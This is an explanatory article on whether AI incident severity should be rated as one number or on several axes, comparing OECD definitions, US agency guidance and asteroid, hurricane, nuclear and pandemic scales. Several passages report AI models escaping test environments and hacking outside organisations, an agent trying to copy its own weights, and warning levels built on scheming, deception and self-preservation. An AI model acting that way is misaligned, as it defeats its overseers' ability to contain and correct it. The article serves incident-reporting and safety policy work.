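# Should AI Incident Severity Be Rated on One Number or on Several Axes?

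## What an AI incident severity rating is and what it is used for

An AI incident severity rating is a standard record of how bad an event involving an AI system was or could have become. Companies assign these ratings when their systems go wrong, as do regulators who receive reports and researchers who keep public databases of AI failures. Incident reporting is much older than AI. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) describes how hospitals, airlines, factories and utilities collect reports to find root causes and stop failures from recurring. Anyone who collects many reports needs a way to separate serious incidents from minor ones.

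Two invented cases show why that is hard. In the first, an assistant built into a tax app tells four million people the wrong filing deadline. The company corrects the error the next day and refunds the small late fees that some of them paid. In the second, a hospital's software for reading eye scans misses a treatable disease in one patient. The patient permanently loses sight in one eye, but the fault harms nobody else.

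A reporting form might have a single box marked "Severity, 1 to 5". The tax error is far worse if severity means how many people the fault reached, but the lost eye is worse if it means the harm to the worst-off person or whether the damage can be undone. A rater with only one box has to choose between these meanings privately, and the next rater may choose differently.

### The basic terms

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published an early official vocabulary for AI incidents. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an **AI incident** as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm may be injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of human rights or of certain legal protections, or damage to property,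 communities or the environment. An **AI hazard** is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident. Hazards include **near misses**, which could easily have caused an incident but did not.

Severity can therefore refer to realised harm, which is the harm that happened, or potential harm, which is the harm that could have happened. If a nurse had looked at the eye scan again and caught the disease in time, the realised harm would have been close to nil, but the potential harm would still have been a lost eye. On a form that records only realised harm, that near miss would be at the bottom of the scale, even though the software had failed in exactly the same way.

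Potential harm is also the harder of the two to rate. Perset and Aranda treat risk as a function of both the probability of an event and the severity of its consequences, so a rater scoring a near miss has to decide whether to count probability. One rater may score the worst plausible outcome, while another may give the same event a lower score because that outcome was unlikely. Unless the scheme specifies which method to use, the two scores measure different things.

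Most severity scales are **ordinal scales**, meaning that level 4 is worse than level 3, but the steps between levels are not necessarily equal. An **axis** is one dimension of an incident that raters score separately, such as breadth (how many people, systems or jurisdictions the incident reached) or reversibility (whether anyone can restore the earlier state, and how much time, money and effort that would take). An incident's **severity profile** lists its rating on each axis. An **aggregation rule** turns a profile into one number.

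The choice of rule matters a good deal. The table below rates each invented case from 1 to 5 on three axes, with 5 the worst, and then applies three rules. The maximum rule gives the incident the level of its worst axis. The other two rules are weighted means, which multiply each rating by a weight and add the results. One uses equal weights, and the other puts 60% of the weight on breadth and 20% on each of the other axes.

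| | Wrong tax deadline | Lost eye |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to each person | 1 | 4 |
| Breadth | 5 | 1 |
| Irreversibility | 1 | 5 |
| Maximum rule | 5 | 5 |
| Mean, equal weights | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| Mean, 60% on breadth | 3.4 | 2.4 |

With the same six ratings, the two cases tie under one rule, the lost eye is rated worse under another, and the tax error is rated worse under the third. The two rules that use a mean also treat the steps of an ordinal scale as equal, though nothing in the ratings shows that they are.

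### The OECD's ladder

Perset and Aranda also propose grades. An AI incident is a **serious AI incident** if it causes a death or serious harm to health, a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure, a serious violation of rights, or serious harm to property, communities or the environment. A serious incident is an **AI disaster** if it disrupts the functioning of a community or society and may "test or exceed its capacity to cope" with its own resources. They grade potential harm as either an **AI hazard** or a **serious AI hazard**.

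For realised harm, this is a single ordinal scale with a built-in rule for combining different kinds of harm. Any one of the listed harms is enough to make an incident serious, so the worst kind sets the grade and milder kinds cannot lower it. Only the clause on infrastructure explicitly mentions reversibility. The step up to disaster depends on how well the affected society can cope.

On this ladder, the lost eye is very probably a serious incident because it seriously harms one person's health. The tax error is an ordinary incident at most, and its four million users do not obviously change that. Perset and Aranda do allow that smaller incidents can add up to a serious one, but they do not say how many it takes.

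The categories for potential harm are coarser than those for actual harm. A serious AI hazard is anything that could plausibly lead to a serious incident or a disaster, so an event that nearly killed one person and an event that nearly overwhelmed a country get the same label. Losing that distinction is a drawback for anyone who worries mainly about rare catastrophes.

Perset and Aranda present the ladder as a starting point. They let each jurisdiction define seriousness and leave for later the question of how to assess it. An annex lists eleven dimensions of harm drawn from a review of more than 30 frameworks and legal instruments. "Level of severity" is one of them, alongside reversibility and geographic scale. The paper therefore contains both a ladder that gives each event a single grade and a list of dimensions that could serve as separate axes. Perset and Aranda leave the relation between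 the two to a planned common reporting framework.

### Four uses of a rating

Much of the disagreement about how to rate AI incidents arises because people want to use the rating for different purposes. Healey (2026) describes a similar problem in cybersecurity in *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?*, arguing that policymakers who hope to harmonise reporting rules need a framework that ties reporting to public policy purposes. For AI incidents, four uses matter most.

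People inside a company use a severity rating to choose a response. An engineer who sees an AI agent behaving strangely at night has to decide within minutes, with poor information, whether to watch it, shut it down or wake the executives. The engineer cares more about what could happen next than about the damage so far, and whether the problem is still spreading may matter most. The first rating can be wrong as long as someone revises it.

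Lawmakers use severity to trigger a duty, usually a duty to report. A company needs to know whether an incident meets the legal threshold, and a court may later check its answer, so finer grades above the threshold add little. Small differences in how the threshold is worded can matter more. The March 2024 text of the European Union's AI Act counts any infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights as a serious incident, whereas the OECD definition requires a *serious* violation or breach. A minor infringement could therefore be a serious incident under the Act and an ordinary one under the OECD's definition, although Perset and Aranda, who reprint the Act's text, say that their OECD definition aligns with it.

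Officials and journalists use ratings to inform the public. Most people know nothing about the system involved and will not study a table of scores, but they need to know whether to worry and whether to do anything. A short label helps them if it means the same thing each time. But some incidents are hard to sum up in one label. Dixon and Frase mention a fake AI-generated image from 2023 that showed an explosion near the Pentagon. It spread widely on social media and caused a brief dip in the US stock market before experts exposed it. Because the image reached many people but did little lasting damage, its rating could be high or low depending on which of these is measured.

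Finally, researchers use ratings to compile statistics on whether incidents are getting worse, in which sectors, and from what causes. They can wait months for a rating, but they need raters to apply the scale consistently across thousands of cases over many years. Dixon and Frase found that voluntary reporting in American healthcare had left incidents out and produced data that nobody could compare. They saw the same problem in the two main public collections of AI incidents, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository, which each had their own definitions and categories of harm.

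A severity profile is attractive for this last use because researchers can combine separate ratings later but cannot recover them from a total. The AI Incident Tracker at MIT produces such profiles. MIT's *Harm Taxonomy* explains that a language model reads the reports in the AI Incident Database and rates each incident in 13 categories of harm, including physical harm, financial loss and psychological harm. Each category has five levels, from Negligible to Catastrophic, and an incident with no reported harm in a category is rated Negligible there. Because the axes are kinds of harm, breadth and reversibility have no ratings of their own. The scale also measures only harm from individual incidents, so it leaves out diffuse harms that build up over many events, such as lost jobs. Researchers can reasonably use such a table to count Catastrophic incidents, but it would be of little use to an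 engineer deciding whether to shut down an agent.

These needs conflict. A rating made in the first hour, from a guess about potential harm, will distort statistics on realised harm unless someone corrects it later. A legal threshold also gives companies a reason to rate incidents just below it, which makes the rating less useful to the engineers and statisticians who rely on it.

### An unsettled question in American guidance

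In October 2026, it became clear that governments are far from an agreed method for rating severity. That summer, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies disclosed that their models had escaped from testing environments and hacked real organisations and websites, according to Johnson's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026). The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) then issued ten voluntary practices for developers in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026).

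"Super intelligence" (SI) in the title is these agencies' term for what others call AI. An executive order of 29 September 2026, summarised in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), replaced the older term in federal usage. Existing legal definitions remain unchanged for now, according to Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, and Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found that some agencies still wrote "AI" in December. Elsewhere, the term usually refers to a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, but the guidance does not require a system to exceed them. The agencies define an SI agent as a system that can interact with an environment, receive information and act autonomously towards a goal.

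The events the American agencies ask developers to rate also differ from incidents as the OECD defines them. In their terms, an "SI control incident" occurs when an agent does something significant that nobody told it to do and thereby undermines its operator's rules, safeguards or security. It does not have to affect anyone outside the company. If an agent escapes its test environment, looks around an outside server and leaves without doing damage, it has caused a control incident under the agencies' definition but may have caused only a hazard under the OECD's. If a criminal tricks an agent into harming someone by hiding instructions in a web page, the OECD would count an AI incident, but the agencies treat the agent's actions as instructed and so would not make them the primary cause of a control incident. Two registers using these definitions could therefore count different events.

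The agencies write that control incidents vary in severity, with factors such as the uninstructed actions taken and the degree of impact on internal or external systems. An incident can easily rate high on one of these factors and low on the other. For example, an agent might try to copy its own model weights to an outside machine and fail because of a network fault, which would be an alarming action with no impact. Under practice 2.1, developers should establish "clear indicators, criteria, and severity scoring" for control incidents and near misses, but the practice doesn't specify the number of levels or how to combine the two factors. Two laboratories could therefore both follow it and produce scores that no outsider could compare. The agencies list "Incident Severity Scores" among areas for future work, even though they expect that severity may determine which of their other practices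 apply.

On 14 May 2026, NIST gathered more than 400 people from government, industry and universities to discuss incident management. The opening slides, *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), split the field into attacks on AI systems and harms from their misuse or malfunction. They gave a working definition of each but no severity scale for either. NIST published its account of the workshop, Internal Report 8621, in the autumn. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (NIST, 2026), the bulletin announcing the report, lists several areas for future work, including an update of NIST's guidelines on cybersecurity incidents, evidence collection, information sharing and a clearer division of responsibilities between developers, deployers and users, but it does not list severity scoring.

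There are four main positions on how a scheme should work. Some people would give every incident a level on a single scale, as astronomers do for threatening asteroids and forecasters do for hurricanes. Others would rate several axes separately and publish all the ratings without a total. A third group would record the axes and then compute a score from them using a published rule. A fourth group would use no severity score, only a short set of questions or thresholds, each tied directly to a required action.

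## The case for one number: asteroid, hurricane and nuclear scales

The argument for a single severity level draws on three fields that adopted one long before anyone rated AI incidents. Astronomers rate asteroid threats from 0 to 10, American forecasters rate hurricanes from 1 to 5, and nuclear regulators rate accidents from 0 to 7. Richard Binzel, the planetary scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who created the asteroid scale, wanted "a simple system conveying clear, consistent information", according to MIT's *Revised asteroid scale aids understanding of impact risk*. In an interview for Rayl's *Astronomers Revise Torino Scale Asteroid Advisory System* (2005), he said it was meant to let scientists convey concisely "how much real danger, or lack thereof" a new object poses.

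Supporters can claim four advantages for a single-number scale. People remember a level more easily than a table of ratings. *How astronomers rank dangerous asteroids (and what that means for you)*, from The Planetary Society, points out that the words "category 5" are enough to tell people a major hurricane is coming. Anyone can compare events that happened decades apart. Officials can decide in advance what to do at each level. Countries that disagree about much else can still share a scale. The record of the asteroid, hurricane and nuclear scales supports some of these claims much better than others.

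### How astronomers build the Torino scale

The International Astronomical Union adopted the Torino scale in 1999, mainly as a tool for talking to the public. NASA publishes the current wording. To rate an object, astronomers estimate the probability that it will hit Earth and the energy an impact would release, then look up both values on a chart. Binzel divided the chart into regions, each with a level from 0 to 10 and one of five colours.

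| Level | Colour | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | White | Collision effectively ruled out, or an object too small to do damage |
| 1 | Green | Routine discovery with an extremely unlikely collision |
| 2–4 | Yellow | Object that deserves astronomers' attention; levels 3 and 4 require at least a 1% chance of local (3) or regional (4) destruction |
| 5–7 | Orange | Serious but uncertain threat of regional devastation (5) or global catastrophe (6 and 7) |
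| 8–10 | Red | Certain collision with local (8), regional (9) or global (10) effects |

Each level combines two dimensions, and someone who hears only the level can recover them only roughly. Binzel also had to decide which combinations are worse, and his ranking is open to dispute. He ranked a certain collision that destroys a locality (level 8) above a very close encounter with a large object that might cause a global catastrophe or might miss (level 7). Level 8 collisions happen on average between once in 50 years and once in several thousand years. A person who cares most about the survival of civilisation might want the opposite order, but someone who sees only a 7 or an 8 can't tell that the order was a judgment.

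Chesley, Chodas and colleagues (2002) noticed a similar bias lower on the Torino scale. In *Quantifying the Risk Posed by Potential Earth Impacts*, they multiplied each object's impact probability by its energy to get an expected energy, which they considered the right measure of the threat to people and the environment. They found that, compared with this measure, the Torino scale underemphasizes very large impacts and gives small ones more prominence than the threat alone would justify.

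Binzel concedes in the abstract of *The Torino Impact Hazard Scale* (2000) that there is "no unique or perfect translation" of a problem with many dimensions into a system with one. Even for this scale, the best-known example of a single number, he recommends that astronomers always report the level together with the date of the close encounter, because the level does not account for how much time is left.

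### Why astronomers reworded the scale in 2005

The first version of the scale frightened people. *Asteroid Threat Scale Revised* (Britt, 2005) reports that it described objects at levels 2 to 4 as "meriting concern", and that some objects made headlines even though their chance of hitting Earth was around one in a million. New observations then ruled out the impact, usually within days or weeks. Donald Yeomans, who managed NASA's near-Earth object programme, said in *Impact risk scale revised* (Adler, 2005) that this sequence damaged the programme's credibility because the public saw NASA predict an impact one day and withdraw the prediction the next.

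MIT News (2005) reported that, after consulting astronomers around the world for nearly a year, the asteroid scale's maintainers revised the descriptions of its levels but kept the numbers. The description of level 2 now explicitly says that the public has no cause for concern. Those for levels 1 to 4 add that new observations will probably lower the object's rating to 0. Levels 3 and 4 call for attention from the public and officials only if the encounter is less than a decade away, and levels 5 and 6 have separate time limits for government planning. The descriptions thus reintroduce the time left before impact, which isn't used to calculate the level.

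Some critics thought that better wording did not address the main problem. Benny Peiser, a researcher at Liverpool John Moores University, told Britt that the central issue was the reliability of the observations, which astronomers' scales did not show. Brian Marsden, an astronomer at the Harvard-Smithsonian Center for Astrophysics, proposed a different number, the Purgatorio Ratio. It divides how long astronomers have tracked an object by the time left until the first possible impact. Marsden argued that the public should hear nothing about an object whose ratio is below 0.01. He hoped this would stop ratings from jumping "all over the place from day to day".

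Both critics wanted the public to know how far to trust a rating, though neither asked for a full severity profile. An early AI incident report has the same weakness, because "level 3" on the form can be either an engineer's first guess at a fault's severity or a conclusion reached after months of investigation.

### The Palermo scale, a second number for specialists

Nearly all the possible impacts that astronomers detect are at Torino level 0, so the scale is little help in deciding which objects to observe. Chesley and colleagues listed other features that made it awkward for experts. An impact in 90 days gets the same level as an identical one in 90 years. The scale can also give very different objects the same level and nearly identical objects different levels. They added that these features made the scale more effective for a wide audience, so they proposed a second scale and left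 the first in place.

A page from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, *The Palermo Technical Impact Hazard Scale*, gives the formula:

PS = log10 [ P / (f × T) ], where f = 0.03 × E^(−0.8)

P is the probability of the predicted impact, T is the number of years until it would happen, and E is its energy in megatons of TNT. The term f is the chance in any one year of an impact with at least that energy. Multiplying f by T gives the background risk, which is the risk of a random impact of that size or larger before the same date. A Palermo value of 0 means that the probability of the predicted impact equals the background risk. Because the scale is logarithmic, −2 means that it is a hundredth of the background risk and +2 means that it is a hundred times as high.

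Asteroid 2024 YR4, which a telescope in Chile discovered on 27 December 2024, shows how this works. In January 2025, NASA estimated that it was about 56 metres wide and would strike at 17 kilometres per second, which implies an energy of roughly 8 megatons. For that energy, the formula gives f as about 0.0057, or one such impact about every 175 years. Over the 7.8 years from February 2025 to the possible impact in December 2032, the background risk is about 4.5%. The European Space Agency (ESA) put the asteroid's own chance of impact at 2.8% at its peak. The ratio of 2.8% to the background risk is roughly 0.63, and its logarithm is −0.20, which matches the peak value in ESA's *Newsletter March 2025* (2025).

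The same asteroid would have had a Palermo value of about +1.3 if it had been due in 90 days and about −1.3 if it had been due in 90 years. Its Torino level would have been 3 in both cases.

The two scales can also put objects in opposite orders. ESA lists another asteroid, 2002 NT7, with a peak of +0.18 on the Palermo scale but only level 1 on the Torino scale. 2024 YR4 was lower on the Palermo scale, at −0.20, but higher on the Torino scale, at level 3. A third object, 1950 DA, reached +0.17 on the Palermo scale but has no Torino level, because its possible impact is in 2880 and the Torino scale covers only the next hundred years. Both scales use the same three facts about each object (probability, energy and date), but they rank objects differently because they serve different audiences.

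### How the scales performed in early 2025

The chance that 2024 YR4 would hit Earth rose for seven weeks and then fell sharply. The table gives the main dates, using NASA's probabilities from late January onwards. The Palermo values come from the formula above, with an energy of 8 megatons throughout.

| Date | Chance of impact | Torino level | Palermo value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late December 2024 | 0.05% | 0 or 1 | −2.0 |
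| 27 January 2025 | 1.2% | 3 | −0.6 |
| 18 February 2025 | 3.1% | 3 | −0.2 |
| 19 February 2025 | 1.5% | 3 | −0.5 |
| 24 February 2025 | 0.004% | 0 | −3.0 |

NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) reports that the peak of 3.1% was the highest impact probability NASA had ever recorded for an object of this size or larger. The rise was a normal part of tracking an asteroid. Astronomers start with a wide region of possible positions, and each observation shrinks it. As long as Earth remains inside, it takes up a growing share of the region, so the probability rises. Once Earth falls outside, the probability drops to almost nothing. ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025) describes this pattern as well understood.

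In some ways the single level worked well. The estimated probability of impact changed constantly, but the level stayed at 3 for more than three weeks. On 18 February, three centres in the United States and Europe calculated probabilities of 3.1%, 2.8% and 2.3%, all of which gave the same level. Borzych (2025) judged the public messaging generally a success in *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4*, a review for NASA based on 36 interviews and about 900 emails. Journalists often asked why the probability kept changing, but most reported it without sensationalism.

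The boundaries between Torino levels caused some trouble at the start, as Chesley and colleagues had warned. In late December the centres' impact probabilities were within 20% of one another, yet the two European systems put the asteroid at level 1 and the American one put it at 0. A month later the asteroid went straight from 1 to 3, because neighbouring regions on the Torino chart do not always have consecutive numbers.

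The case of asteroid 2024 YR4 gave less support to the claim that a level can trigger a fixed response. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), a collaboration of observers that the United Nations recommended, must issue a warning when an object wider than about 10 metres has more than a 1% chance of impact. IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025) states this rule without mentioning the Torino scale. The asteroid was at level 3 when IAWN issued its first warning on 29 January, but only because level 3 also begins at a 1% chance. A separate group of space agencies plans a mission to deflect an asteroid if the chance of impact is above 1%, the object is wider than 50 metres and the impact would come within 50 years. By the estimates of the time, 2024 YR4 met all three thresholds, but on 5 February the group decided that it was too early to recommend specific missions and that it would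 wait for more data. In exercises, planners had usually started such work at Torino level 1. Borzych concluded that this was too early in practice and that NASA should change the exercises.

Borzych also found people who could have used the level but never received it. Astronomers who study asteroids' physical properties did not routinely watch the risk list. NASA's infrared telescope in Hawaii could have observed 2024 YR4 until 2 January, but its observers did not know that the asteroid had reached level 1. One observing programme has since set up automatic alerts for any object at level 1 or above. This supports using one number, because software can act on "level 1 or higher" without anyone interpreting a profile.

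Marsden's ratio would not have prevented the scare. The possible impact was eight years away, so astronomers needed only about four weeks of tracking to pass his threshold of 0.01. They would have reached it around 25 January, two days before the asteroid rose to level 3.

### Hurricane categories and the dangers they leave out

The Saffir-Simpson scale assigns a hurricane's category based only on the storm's highest sustained wind speed, averaged over one minute, so forecasters don't have to combine several dimensions.

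| Category | Miles per hour | Kilometres per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74–95 | 119–153 |
| 2 | 96–110 | 154–177 |
| 3 | 111–129 | 178–208 |
| 4 | 130–156 | 209–251 |
| 5 | 157 or more | 252 or more |

Herbert Saffir, an engineer, and Robert Simpson, a meteorologist, developed the hurricane scale around 1970. For decades its tables gave each category a range of central air pressure and of storm surge, the rise in sea level that a storm pushes ashore, as well as a range of wind speed. The three measures often disagreed. Hurricane Charley hit Florida in 2004 as a category 4 storm with a surge of about 7 feet. Hurricane Ike, a much larger storm, hit Texas in 2008 as a category 2, and its surge reached 15 to 20 feet. Surge also depends on the shape of the coast and the depth of the water offshore, so no table could match it reliably to wind speed. In 2010 the US National Hurricane Center removed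 surge and pressure from the scale, leaving only wind speed.

The category now measures wind more accurately but gives no information about water, which often kills more people. Hurricane Sandy had winds of about 80 miles per hour when it reached New Jersey in October 2012, equivalent to category 1. The National Hurricane Center counted 72 direct deaths in the United States and attributed 41 of them to the storm surge. Hurricane Florence weakened from category 4 to category 1 before it reached North Carolina in September 2018, then slowed sharply and dropped as much as 36 inches of rain. Of the 22 deaths in the United States that the center attributed directly to Florence, 17 came from freshwater flooding.

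Forecasters can fairly reply that a hurricane's category measures wind and that they have other ways to warn people about water. Since 2017 the National Hurricane Center has issued separate storm surge warnings. This is a good defence of the scale as a measurement, though experiments would have to test whether the public understands a category as a wind speed or as a rating of the whole storm. It is a weaker defence of using one number for severity. If officials need a surge warning and a rainfall forecast as well as the better-known category to decide whom to evacuate, they are using several separate ratings.

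A regulator could make the same trade-off for AI, for example by rating incidents only by the number of people affected. Different raters could reproduce that rating, but the patient's lost eye would be at the bottom of the scale.

### How the nuclear scale combines three criteria

The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) is the closest of the three to what an AI incident register would need. It rates human-made events after they happen, and it covers failures that hurt nobody. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency developed it in 1990. According to IAEA's *International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)*, regulators consider each event under three criteria:

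- **People and the environment:** the radiation doses that people received and the radioactive material that escaped.
- **Radiological barriers and control:** the damage inside a facility, such as a melted reactor core, even if little radiation escaped.
- **Defence in depth:** the failure of the layers of safeguards that should prevent an accident, even if no accident followed.

Regulators rate the event separately under each criterion that applies and use the highest rating. Level 0 is for events with no safety significance, levels 1 to 3 are incidents, and levels 4 to 7 are accidents. Each step up is supposed to represent an event about ten times as severe. The meaning of that is fairly clear for a release of radioactive material, which people can measure, but harder to explain for a failed safeguard.

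As with the Torino scale, the published number does not show what went into it. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania is rated level 5 because it badly damaged a reactor core, though little radiation reached the public. The 1987 accident in Goiânia, Brazil, is also rated level 5. Scavengers took a radiation source from an abandoned clinic and broke it open, and four people died. Someone who knows only the level cannot tell that the first accident was chiefly an engineering failure and the second a public health disaster.

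The third criterion covers near misses. An event in which every safeguard failed but no harm resulted can reach level 3 at most. INES therefore puts near misses on the same scale as accidents, whereas the OECD's ladder for AI has separate categories for hazards and incidents. A single scale makes it easy to compare a near miss with an accident, but the designers of INES had to decide that even the worst near miss is less severe than the mildest accident. This ranking is probably sensible for a hospital's faulty software, but it is harder to accept for an AI system that came close to causing a catastrophe.

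INES has worked better as a common way to describe events than as a trigger for action. Almost 80 countries have appointed national officers for it, and the IAEA encourages them to share information on events at level 2 or above. Yet the IAEA says nobody should use the scale to trigger an emergency response or to compare the safety of facilities, organisations or countries. The first restriction makes sense because regulators often cannot settle a rating until long after the event. The two restrictions rule out much of what supporters of a single number hope to use it for.

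### The dispute over Fukushima

The best-known argument about INES concerns the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, which followed an earthquake and tsunami on 11 March 2011. On 18 March, Japanese regulators rated the damage at three reactors as level 5. On 12 April they treated the three as a single event, added up the radioactive releases and raised the rating to 7, the maximum, which only the 1986 Chernobyl disaster had received before.

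Many people found it misleading to give Fukushima the same rating as Chernobyl. Regulators estimated at the time that Fukushima had released radioactive material equivalent to about 370,000 terabecquerels (a unit of radioactivity) of iodine-131. The usual figure for Chernobyl is 5.2 million, around fourteen times as much. About 30 plant workers and firefighters died within months of the Chernobyl explosion, most of them from acute radiation sickness, which killed nobody at Fukushima. If each level stands for a tenfold increase, the two accidents should be about one level apart, but they share a level because the scale stops at 7.

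Defenders of the rating reply that level 7 has a lower limit but no upper one. It covers any major release with widespread effects on health and the environment, and Fukushima's release was several times larger than the minimum. They argue that the rating correctly placed the accident in the most serious class, and that anyone who concluded it was *equal* to Chernobyl had misread the scale. They are right about the definition, but that does not help much with public communication, which is the purpose of INES, because the misreading was so easy to make.

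David Smythe, a British geophysicist, proposed a replacement later in 2011. His formula takes the logarithm of 20 times the release in terabecquerels, with no upper limit. It gives Chernobyl 8.0 and, using the regulators' early estimate, gives Fukushima 6.9, which puts the two accidents in the right order and shows the gap between them. But like the hurricane forecasters, Smythe made the number more precise by leaving out the dimensions that would not fit. His scale counts only radioactive material that escapes into the air outside the plant, so it ignores contamination of the sea and gives 0 to an accident that stays inside the building, however close it came to disaster.

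### Dorigo's Torino scale for AI

In a 2023 post on the blogging site Science 2.0, the particle physicist Tommaso Dorigo proposed a Torino scale for AI. He wanted to rate possible threats over the next 10 and 30 years, from stock market disruption to a superintelligent system with goals that conflict with humanity's. His index would run from 0 to 10 and combine three grades of severity with five bands of likelihood (below 0.01%, 0.01% to 1%, 1% to 10%, 10% to 50%, and above 50%).

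| Severity of the threat | Index |
|---|---|
| Low: limited to a region, a closed system or a topic | 0 to 4, depending on likelihood |
| Medium: major disruption to society, a large part of the population or the environment | From 4 at very low likelihood to 8 at high likelihood |
| High: a threat to humanity's existence | 9 at very low likelihood, 10 at any higher likelihood |

Dorigo borrowed the Torino scale's name and range but reversed its priorities. On the asteroid scale, a certain local disaster outranks an uncertain global one. On Dorigo's scale, a threat to humanity's existence with a likelihood of 0.02% gets a 10, while a medium threat with a likelihood just under 50% gets an 8. He wrote that he hoped to direct attention to the threats with the highest product of likelihood and severity, but his rule does not calculate that product. Once an existential threat's likelihood passes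 0.01%, even a thousandfold increase does not change its rating. He also gave no rating for a medium threat with a likelihood above 50%.

A more basic difference is that astronomers can calculate an orbit and estimate an energy, and nobody has equivalents for AI. Dorigo called his likelihoods "totally arbitrary" and his severity levels very debatable, and he warned against using the index to allocate resources. He still thought the exercise worthwhile because people who disagree about specific numbers have something definite to discuss. That is a reasonable use for a number, but it is far from the clear and consistent information Binzel had in mind. The scale is also of little use for recording incidents, because the wrong tax deadline and the lost eye would both count as low severity, along with nearly every incident in today's databases.

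### Warning levels for loss of control

In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, a newer proposal published by the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) set out warning levels for one kind of danger, loss of control. They define this as a state in which an AI system departs from its authorised limits and its operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse the results. They modelled the levels on public warning systems, including Britain's terrorism threat levels and the US military's DEFCON levels.

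The ratings depend on evidence of seven behaviours: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, goal misgeneralisation (competently pursuing the wrong goal in new situations) and gradual drift away from safe behaviour. The summary refers to five levels, but the scale has six, including the baseline.

| Level | Colour and name | Main criteria | What separates it from the level below |
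|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | White, baseline | No sign of the behaviours anywhere | – |
| 1 | Green, low | Signs only in research or controlled tests | Whether anyone has seen the behaviour |
| 2 | Yellow, medium | Isolated incidents in deployed systems, or several studies that find the same behaviour | Where it occurs and how well researchers have established it |
| 3 | Orange, high | A consistent pattern across deployments, or two or more behaviours together | Frequency and combination |
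| 4 | Red, severe | Widespread incidents, three or more behaviours in one case, strategic concealment or measurable harm | Extent, concealment and harm |
| 5 | Black, emergency | Controls fundamentally compromised, corrections ineffective and harm at scale | Whether anyone can still contain it |

This single scale combines at least five dimensions: where a behaviour occurred, how often, in what combination, how much harm it did and whether people can still stop it. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also mark the point on the scale beyond which nobody can restore a system to a safe state without destructive measures, so it includes reversibility as well. The order makes sense if trouble develops as they expect, starting in laboratories, spreading gradually through deployed systems and doing serious harm only later. In that case, the dimensions rise together and one number can represent them all.

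Real events do not have to follow that order. The models whose escapes AI companies disclosed in the summer of 2026 were undergoing tests, which suggests level 1. But they hacked organisations outside the laboratory, and if a break-in counts as measurable harm, this meets one of the criteria for level 4. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues join many of their criteria with "and/or", so it is unclear whether meeting one is enough. A rater who thinks it is would choose red, while one who goes by where the models were running would choose green.

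## The case for separate axes

For the AI models that escaped in the summer of 2026, a rater using a severity profile would record that the models were being tested, that they broke into outside systems, and how far their developers contained them. The rater would not have to choose between green and red, and readers could use whichever facts they needed.

People who favour separate axes have a practical argument and an argument about values. The practical argument is that different dimensions of an incident call for different actions, often by different people. If a fault is still spreading, an engineer has to shut something down. If it has permanently injured someone, the company's lawyers have to arrange compensation, and if it has reached millions of users, somebody has to notify them. None of these people can tell from a combined score of 3.4 whether they need to act.

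One argument for separate axes is that there is no agreed way to compare the severity of some harms. To put a death and a leak of private messages on the same scale, someone has to decide how large a leak would be as bad as a death. American regulators put a dollar value on a prevented death when they assess new rules, but no figure for lost privacy is as well established, and another country could reject both figures. A single-number scheme relies on such judgments even if its designers never wrote them down.

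### How pandemic planners moved from one axis to two

In February 2007, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) introduced the five-category Pandemic Severity Index. According to CDC's *HHS Unveils Two Efforts to Advance Pandemic Flu Preparedness* (2007), the agency modelled the index on hurricane categories and based it mainly on the percentage of infected people who die. Category 1 described a pandemic as harmful as a severe flu season, and category 5 described one at least as bad as the 1918 pandemic. Julie Gerberding, the CDC's director, expected memories of Hurricane Katrina to help people understand the index. "We have embedded in our minds different levels of severity," she said in CIDRAP's *HHS ties pandemic mitigation advice to severity*.

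The index could rely on the death rate because it assumed that any pandemic would make 30% of Americans ill, as Qualls, Levitt and colleagues (2017) explain in *Community Mitigation Guidelines to Prevent Pandemic Influenza*. The 2009 H1N1 flu pandemic exposed the weakness of this approach, because about 20% of Americans fell ill and the death rate was hard to measure when officials most needed it. Early reports to the CDC implied that 0.3% of patients were dying, roughly ten times the later estimate, because doctors were more likely to see severe cases. Deaths can also come weeks after the first symptoms.

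The CDC replaced the index with a framework with two axes, transmissibility and clinical severity. *Novel Framework for Assessing Epidemiologic Effects of Influenza Epidemics and Pandemics* (Reed, Biggerstaff and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-stage assessment. In the first weeks, officials rate the virus on each axis only as low to moderate or moderate to high, which gives four quadrants. If the virus spreads easily but is no deadlier than seasonal flu, they may try to slow transmission and prepare schools and workplaces for absences. If it is unusually deadly, they may also arrange early treatment for everyone who falls ill. Once better data arrive, they rate transmissibility from 1 to 5 and clinical severity from 1 to 7.

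The 2009 pandemic scored 3 for transmissibility and 2 for clinical severity overall, but the scores differed sharply by age. People under 18 scored 5 and 1, because many caught the virus and very few died. People over 65 scored 2 and 4, because few caught it but those who did were in much more danger. An official planning school closures would need the transmissibility score for people under 18, while one planning hospital care for the elderly would need the severity score for people over 65.

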